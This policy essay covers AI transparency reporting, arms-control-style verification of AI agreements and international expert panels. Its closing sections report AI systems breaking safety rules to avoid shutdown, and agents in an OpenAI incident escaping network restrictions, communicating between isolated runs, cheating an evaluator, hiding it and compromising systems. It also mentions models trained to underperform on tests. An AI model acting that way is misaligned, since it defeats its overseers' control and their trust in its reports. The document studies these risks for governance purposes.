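SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a false statement had a 10% chance of leading to that fine, the expected cost would be $100,000, which even the smallest of these developers takes in as revenue in under two hours. Damage to a developer's reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent.

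Statements can also be true but vague. In principle, a sceptical reader can deal with this by assuming the least reassuring thing the words allow. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Such a reader would have guessed a speedup of just under two times, which was also Anthropic's private estimate.

This works only when a statement limits what could be true. A company that writes "we conduct red teaming" may have a large team or one part-time contractor. If B assumed the worst about every such statement, it would learn almost nothing from most reports and be unfair to a company with a large team.

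### Comparable measures

The early Hiroshima reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did both. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and those that described red teaming or safety evaluations rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

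The questions were partly to blame. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can truthfully answer by saying it has a policy. But Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, pointing readers to their own documents instead. Unravelling should have led at least those with good results to disclose more.

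The reports are more useful as a picture of the industry. The OECD analysed the first 20 and found, as summarised in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI-generated content were still uncommon. A regulator in a country with little AI industry could learn from this what it can reasonably ask of a developer, even if it could not tell which developer was doing best.

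Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, which they thought could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports twelve may be safer than one that reports none. But without some way to rank developers, X gains little from publishing its 90%, and unravelling never starts. The more structured questions in the new version should make comparison easier. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

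### Knowing what a developer has withheld

Developers' silence is bad news only if B knows that they have something to report. Suppose there are six developers, two each with true figures of 90%, 60% and 30% on the attack test. One developer in each pair has run the test, but B cannot tell which. The tested developers at 90% and 60% publish their results, and the one at 30% hides its result. The four silent developers, including the three that have not run the test, have an average true figure of 52.5%, so the developer hiding its result looks much better to B than it would have if it had published.

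B is often in this position with real developers. If one of them publishes nothing about whether its model can help with a cyberattack, it may have found a dangerous ability, never tested for one, or withheld a result for security reasons. A legal duty to run particular tests would rule out the second explanation. A duty to mark omissions would also help, and SB 53 contains one. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. B can then at least see where something is missing and ask the developer about it.

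### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

If unravelling worked well in AI, most developers would disclose nearly everything their readers cared about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed about their main models. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator is whether the developer names the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release.

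Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost ten points as a result.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a product, whereas reporting risks could lead to lawsuits. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped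 with the tests, so a reader cannot tell how much a model's test results benefited from its having already seen the questions.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The drop of almost a third since 2024 doesn't show that transparency fell by that much, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added new companies. The evidence that companies became less willing to take part is stronger. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy.

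Microsoft published a Hiroshima report in the same month that the researchers approached it. It may have preferred one questionnaire to the other, but a company that wanted credit for reporting without risking a low score would behave the same way. Its refusal does not seem to have harmed it much, although it should have according to the unravelling argument.

Some results fit the argument. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* adds that such firms often share information privately with their clients. B's health ministry may therefore learn more by making disclosure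 a condition of its contract than by waiting for a better public report.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. A frontier developer has more to lose by describing its methods, so IBM's example does not prove that the others could disclose as much with little harm to their business.

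A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe, since companies earn points for disclosing their practices, however good or bad those practices are. A low score can understate what a foreign government can find out. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, but both released the weights of the models that were scored, so that government's engineers could test the models themselves.

Specific questions seem to get better answers than general invitations to be open. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did this. When the index asked its own, partly different, group of 13 companies about it, eight ended up with adequate disclosures, some of them new. This result fits O'Neill's view that people place trust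 well when they can ask follow-up questions. A small country may not get an answer from a large developer, though, and might do better to ask jointly with others.

### What states report about biological weapons

Governments have been sending one another written reports under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for almost forty years. The treaty bans these weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. Instead, members have agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says that the reports are due on 15 April and consist of six forms. The first form covers research centres and laboratories, and others cover outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

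The forms are meant to clear up ambiguity. The equipment in a vaccine factory can also grow microbes for a weapon, so a neighbour that discovers an undeclared plant may suspect that it makes weapons. If the owner has declared the plant every year and described its work, the neighbour has less reason for alarm.

Transparency reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have a disappointing record. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues call the reports a promising tool but list low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access. In most years, fewer than half of the treaty's members have reported at all. The BWC Implementation Support Unit publishes a report on its *CBM Report Submissions* page only if the state agrees, so independent scientists cannot examine many of them. States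 have not updated the forms since 2011, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting in August 2025, although biotechnology has changed enormously over that period.

Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are accurate. The Soviet Union submitted them in the late 1980s while secretly running a vast biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Submitting reports therefore doesn't prove that a state is complying with the treaty.

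When few states report, those that stay silent also draw less suspicion. In the worked example, a refusal to publish lowered the reader's belief that a country was complying from 1/2 to 1/3, because non-compliant countries were twice as likely to refuse. If 50% of compliant countries and 60% of non-compliant ones stay silent, a missing report lowers that belief only to about 0.45. Many governments fail to report because they lack the staff or do not consider it important, and a government with something to hide can look like one of them. A similar scheme for AI would need to help poorer countries to report, both for their own sake and so that a missing report would be stronger evidence of non-compliance.

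The treaty's members set up a working group in 2022 to try to improve matters. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists transparency and verification as separate items among the group's seven topics. The group's ninth session, which ended in August 2026, adopted only a brief procedural report and left the main report in draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Governments that want state reports on AI to include checks should probably not plan to add the checks later.

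### Reports as a record

The best defence of unverified reports is that they commit companies to specific claims. A company that has said nothing about its safeguards can describe them however it likes after an accident. If it has published a claim that it tests every new version for dangerous cyber abilities, and one turns out not to have been tested, others can hold that claim against it. Publishing a false report is therefore risky even if nobody checks it at the time.

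Suppose that, in the worked example, the fear of later exposure cut the share of non-compliant countries that would publish a reassuring report from 80% to 40%. The report would then raise another country's belief that the publisher is complying from 1/2 to about 0.69, which is just enough to justify restraint. The defence therefore depends on whether exposure is likely and damaging enough to deter about half of the non-compliant countries that would otherwise publish, and the risk of exposure did not deter the Soviet government.

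A record is useful only if its statements are specific and remain available to readers. The first Hiroshima reports often failed to meet both requirements. If a company does not say whether a safeguard is in use or only planned, nobody can later show that it lied. A company that answers with a link can also change the linked page later. B can reduce this second problem by saving dated copies of everything the developer of its hospital model publishes.

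Records also show when a developer stops disclosing something. Wan and colleagues noticed that AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. There may be an innocent explanation, but B could not have asked about the change without the earlier report.

SB 53 gives the record some legal force, because California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. A developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises. California has tried to limit this by requiring every framework to address ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights, but a developer can still address them vaguely.

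Someone also has to discover that a statement was false, and this will often be an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the public to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not protect reports to foreign governments. If an engineer found that the published safety record of B's hospital model was false, B would probably hear about it only after California sued or a journalist reported it.

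## How much rivals can safely reveal, and where verification begins

A state that writes its own report can leave out anything that would be dangerous to reveal. Foreign inspectors produce more convincing evidence, but they may see things unrelated to the promise they came to check. The case for building trust through evidence depends on states gaining more by proving their good conduct than they lose through this exposure, and rivals often don't.

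### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two countries that both cut their forces could keep the same balance of power for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries rarely agree to do this mainly because inspectors would learn about more than compliance. They think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain it, because a country that means to comply could let the other side's inspectors go anywhere. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating by making it likely to be discovered, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it has learned in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

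The earlier example of restraint and racing shows why. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that the cheat gets 0. If racing undetected against a restrained rival is worth 4, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than complying if *d* is above 25%. If a secret lead is worth 10 instead of 4, *d* must be above 70%. Above these detection rates, even an untrustworthy country has reason to comply.

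The inspecting country may also be tempted to break the agreement. In the original example, it got 2 by racing against a restrained rival and 3 from mutual restraint. Suppose that every 10 percentage points of detection also give it information that makes racing worth an extra 0.2. It then does better by racing once detection exceeds 50%. If a secret lead is worth 4, any detection rate between 25% and 50% satisfies both countries. If a lead is worth 10, no rate satisfies both, because deterrence requires 70% detection, which is above the 50% limit. An agreement would become possible again if inspections leaked half as much information.

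In Coe and Vaynman's own model, two states bargain over many rounds, and the inspected state has no reason to cheat in secret if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects secret arming, *λ* is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, *G* is what the state would gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the agreement saves the two states together, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next round. The left side is the reward the state risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Faster arming or a larger gain from success requires closer monitoring. But Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military use, some level of monitoring would support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

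Iraq shows why a state with no hidden weapons may still refuse inspections that could help its enemies remove its government. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the security office that protected Saddam. Weapons work could have been concealed at these sites, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

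A state may also worry about what inspections would reveal to its friends. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot ships that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain resisted because it feared that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would discover how weak Britain's forces were, the "bareness of the cupboard".

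Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off seems to have been a serious obstacle in very different periods, though the estimate does not show how often it was decisive, since states had other reasons to arm.

### What a data centre inspection would expose

Suppose two rival states, A and B, promise not to train a model above a certain size without telling each other, and B sends inspectors to one of A's data centres. The inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meter. But without special tools, a person standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing, according to Oxford AIGI, an AI governance research group at Oxford University.

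More access solves that problem but creates others. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who can read a company's internal logs and messages, work alongside its staff and question them. It would be very hard to hide a large training run from these inspectors, but they would also learn how A's engineers train their models. If they could copy the weights, B would have the model without paying to develop it. They might also learn from the logs that A's armed forces use the data centre and what for, and a plan of its power and cooling systems would help anyone who wanted to attack it.

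American and Chinese officials have specific reasons to worry about revealing too much. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the outputs of American ones, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe it will not want Chinese inspectors to have access to the weights of American models. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. Washington could also learn how well its export controls are working from even a simple count of China's chips.

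The danger depends on what the inspectors see. Fist and Khan, in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that leading companies in both countries probably already know most industry-level technical figures, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. Inspectors also cannot steal a model's weights if the developer has already released them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reduced the risk by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could similarly cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones, but a state that wanted to cheat could then do so in its military data centres.

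### From assessment to verification

Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification typically works by detecting violations of agreed rules. It needs a rule and a method that works against a party trying to break it. A voluntary assessment may have neither. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic could decide what to redact. That is tolerable if the main danger is an honest mistake, but a state checking on a rival cannot let the rival choose the evidence. Self-reporting has the same weakness, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that it does not replace external oversight.

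A state cannot verify a rival's promise to "develop AI responsibly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes more definite terms: a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and approval and monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would be severe, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, but whether a run exceeded that limit has a yes or no answer.

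To stop secret runs, the agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes from a single analysis that others could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, 625 times the limit. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but the paper acknowledges that it did not investigate active concealment in enough depth. Verification has to work even against a state that hides its chips in a tunnel and disguises their power supply.

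Limits on computing power are still much easier to verify than promises about safety. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs.

Verification can also produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post, points out that inspectors cannot tell from a failed technical check whether the cause was evasion, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. If they checked 100,000 records a year and one in 10,000 failed by accident, they would have about ten false alarms. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated each one as cheating, but if they dismissed them all, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault. The two sides would need to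 test the system together beforehand and agree how to investigate a failure.

### How managed access limits what inspectors see

Managed access means letting inspectors into a sensitive site while controlling what they can see there. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspected state may then remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If it refuses full access to an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing banned is going on there.

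Such limits mattered in the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The missiles were on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see too much.

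Coe and Vaynman explain that in the second round the Americans proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but both sides now thought the inspections would reveal enough to deter serious cheating and little else. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections partly to hide their own incompetence.

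Inspectors at a data centre could work in a similar way. A's staff would cover the screens, B's inspectors would choose some racks of chips at random, and a device would report only whether those chips had been used in a run above the limit. B would suspect a device supplied by A of being rigged, and A would suspect one supplied by B of copying data. So the two sides could agree on the design, make a batch, and draw lots to decide which devices to install and which to take apart.

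### Oversight, proofs and infrastructure

A group of Chinese and Western researchers working with the Safe AI Forum has tried to find verification methods that the US and Chinese governments could both accept. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. These categories also help to sort other researchers' work, though some methods fit more than one.

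| Approach | What it can check | Whom or what a state must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Records, staff and the physical site | The inspectors, and the completeness of what they see | Familiar from arms control, but untested between rivals on AI |
| Proofs | Which model ran and what it produced | The mathematics, the software and the records | Working prototypes, often too slow for the largest models |
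| Infrastructure | Where chips are and what they are doing | The designers and makers of the equipment | Some features on sale, but none that would resist a determined state |

Oversight depends on people such as inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers. It needs the least new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection can often substitute for tools that are not ready. A neutral third party could in principle remove the trade-off by going everywhere and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman doubt this works in practice, because each side must believe that the monitor would report the other's violations and that the other's spies have not infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

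Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need to trust inspectors. The developer's computer produces a mathematical certificate that a particular model turned a given input into a given output, and a rival state can check the certificate without seeing the model's weights. Producing a certificate has usually taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that this gap has narrowed over the past two years, and that producing proofs as fast as a frontier model runs is increasingly plausible in the coming years.

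In a simpler method, A's data centre records every input and output, and inspectors pick a few records at random, rerun the inputs on a machine that both sides trust and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, so the inspectors need to see very little. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips that add numbers in a different order can get different results, but researchers have built a prototype that deals with this.

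Both methods show what a computer did, but not that it did nothing else. B could receive many valid proofs about A's hospital model while A trained a forbidden model on other chips. One proposal at the workshop would have chips prove that their memory is empty, to show that they hold nothing else. B would still need to be sure it knew about all of A's chips.

Infrastructure-based methods build the checking into the equipment. The simplest establish where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Other methods use sensors to measure a data centre's power consumption, which gives only a rough idea of what the chips are doing. Between rivals, a rough measurement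 can be an advantage because it reveals fewer secrets, as was the case with the INF sensor.

Some chips already on sale can certify which software and model they are running, a feature of confidential computing. This would let B's hospitals confirm that they were using the version testers had approved. But users have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, and the chips have limited protection against physical attack. Current versions are also generally unsuitable for running the largest frontier models at scale.

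Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, go much further, proposing to replace the trusted third party with hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. These processors would combine their records across a data centre and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations", without revealing the exact figure. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run from continuing without the approval of several states. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the first ones to compromise on security. They also say that designing capability tests a developer cannot defeat by training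 its model to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

The makers of such a machine could rig it to favour their own side. China would have to believe that American agencies had not tampered with the design or the factory, and the United States would need the same assurance about China. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design and having all parties monitor the supply chain. *If you can't trust then verify*, another forum post, says that chips trusted by both sides are probably unworkable and that rivals would probably accept physical inspection more readily. The workshop account also questions whether certificates from chips inside a hostile state's data centre would be enough by themselves, and says outside measurements are harder to manipulate in some ways. Combining methods seems most promising, because a cheat would then have to evade the inspectors,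 the chips and the sensors at once.

### Whether voluntary steps lead to verification

Some researchers hope that voluntary reports and assessments will create the habits and institutions that verification needs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system for AI now, with legal authorities and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. Oxford AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that early research and policy can reduce the costs and security worries that would otherwise hinder later agreements. According to the report, even on pessimistic assumptions, rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

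Companies have commercial reasons to build some verification tools. Anthropic has committed to develop a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, which would also help the company detect tampering by its own staff. In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds such tools, so it would benefit from demand for them.

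*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export controls to test verification methods. The engineering lessons would probably carry over to a treaty, but China may not accept the devices as neutral tools for cooperation if they were first used to enforce those controls.

Sceptics think voluntary measures can make governments feel safer than they are. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China do not want the stability that the United States seeks, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. That is too sweeping, since the United States and the Soviet Union also had opposed aims and still eliminated a whole class of missiles. But governments can be falsely reassured even if meaningful arms control is possible. Suppose a government mistakes the self-written report in the worked example for an outside assessor's finding.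 It will put the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 0.75 and show restraint, when the report justifies only 0.53. At 0.53, restraint is worth about 0.65 on average and racing about 1.06, so the government would have done better to ignore the report.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best example, because almost forty years of voluntary reports have not led to verification, though the reports may not be the reason.

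The two sides also disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen told The Straits Times that in the US-China talks "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, in effect argues that Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, and that pledges outsiders cannot check give little reassurance. The INF talks support Dong, since they succeeded once negotiators found a form of inspection both sides could tolerate.

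The hopeful view is therefore more convincing for some voluntary measures than for others. A company can publish candid reports for ten years without making it any easier to catch a state that lies. Experience with secure testing rooms, random checks and tamper-resistant records is much more useful because these methods can work even when the party being examined is dishonest. American and Chinese engineers could first try these methods together on an old model whose weights are already public, so that neither side would have much to lose.

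## Expert panels and scientific exchange between countries

Scientists do several jobs for governments that distrust one another, and a group that is good at one may be badly suited to the others. Some groups assess the available research and tell every government which conclusions it supports. Others advise a regulator that has legal powers to act on their advice. Scientists in rival countries can also talk to each other when their diplomats will not, and work out in detail what an agreement would require.

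A panel that only reads research can change how harmful both governments think a race would be, though it cannot show whether one state is keeping a promise to another. In the worked example of restraint and racing, the trust a country needed before it would show restraint fell from 2/3 to 1/2 when mutual racing was worth −1 instead of 0. Suppose a panel reports that racing is that dangerous, and a government thinks the panel is right with probability *r*. The government will choose restraint if *p*, the probability it gives to its rival being trustworthy, is above (2 − *r*)/(3 − *r*). If *p* is 0.55, the government has to be about 78% sure of the panel's finding. It also has to expect its rival to believe the panel, because a rival that dismisses the warning will probably race. A panel that one side considers biased is therefore of limited use to the other side too.

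### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard account of how experts influence relations between states in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Governments turn to these experts when they face a technical problem and are unsure where their interests lie. Some of the experts then get posts in ministries, where they keep policy moving in the same direction after the initial alarm has passed.

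Haas had earlier studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean, which began in the 1970s and included countries as hostile to each other as Israel and its Arab neighbours. Governments in which marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence supported the clean-up most strongly. This fits the theory, but governments choose which experts to appoint, so some governments may have wanted a cleaner sea before they appointed these experts.

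AI researchers as a whole are not much like the community Haas described. They broadly agree on how to score a benchmark but not on how much misbehaviour in a test reveals about future systems. At a United Nations event in September 2026, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the same UN panel as Barral, said that experts still disagree about what can be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence. People who work on narrower problems, such as cryptographic proofs or tamper-resistant chips, come much closer to Haas's description, because they mostly agree on what would show that a method works.

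### Government approval of climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, is the usual model for an international expert panel. Scientists write its reports, but governments help choose the questions and review the drafts. Delegates from its 195 member governments then meet the authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegates decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

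A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. But the summary can lose useful material during approval. After the approval session in Berlin in April 2014, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates also deleted graphs that grouped countries by income, because the groupings could affect who was expected to cut emissions. The material remained in the full chapters, which few ministers read.

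Governments that approve an expert panel's findings may not stand by them for long. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary the panel's member governments had approved two months earlier. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC.

Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC's method is also slow, with each cycle of reports taking six or seven years. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be finished in late 2028 or 2029.

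### Three AI bodies

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio to chair it. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what goes in. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition, lists a government secretariat hosted by Britain's own AI safety institute. Drafts also go to outside reviewers, who have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

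The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. The Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate and should not dictate how countries govern AI.

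The UN panel may examine only non-military uses of AI. It can study accidents involving AI agents, but not one state's plans to use AI against another's power grid. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in guiding the panel and nominating its members. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

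The European Union's scientific panel instead advises the regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects experts who are independent of any AI developer and must publish declarations of their interests. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union or qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it can respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model and, in a serious case, requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

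| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | Britain chose the chair, who recruits writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| Who controls the text? | The chair and writers | The 40 members, without UN approval | The panel's members |
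| Can it see unpublished evidence? | Only if someone volunteers it | Only if someone volunteers it | It can ask the Commission to request it from a developer |
| Who pays? | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The European Union |
| What powers does it have? | None | None | It can issue alerts, on which the Commission may act |

State B is outside the European Union, so it may learn the least from the most powerful of these bodies. An alert about B's hospital model could lead the Commission to obtain test results that the developer has never published, but B would have no right to see them. The UN panel has much less access, but it gives every government its assessment at the same time. That helps the two countries in the worked example, each of which needs some idea of what the other now believes.

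### The UN panel's first findings

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before a meeting of governments in Geneva, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to UN (2026). The members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online.

The panel found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week. Scientists could not guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems had broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late.

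Other findings should make governments careful about applying foreign evidence at home. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, but it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. The United Nations panel added that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

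Little of this would have surprised officials in London or Beijing, who have their own specialists, but a small importing country gains more. According to Euronews (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. That is too hopeful, since B still could not test the hospital model, but B's officials would have a better idea of what to ask.

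The panel's first thematic brief, a shorter study of a single issue, followed on 21 September and examined an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

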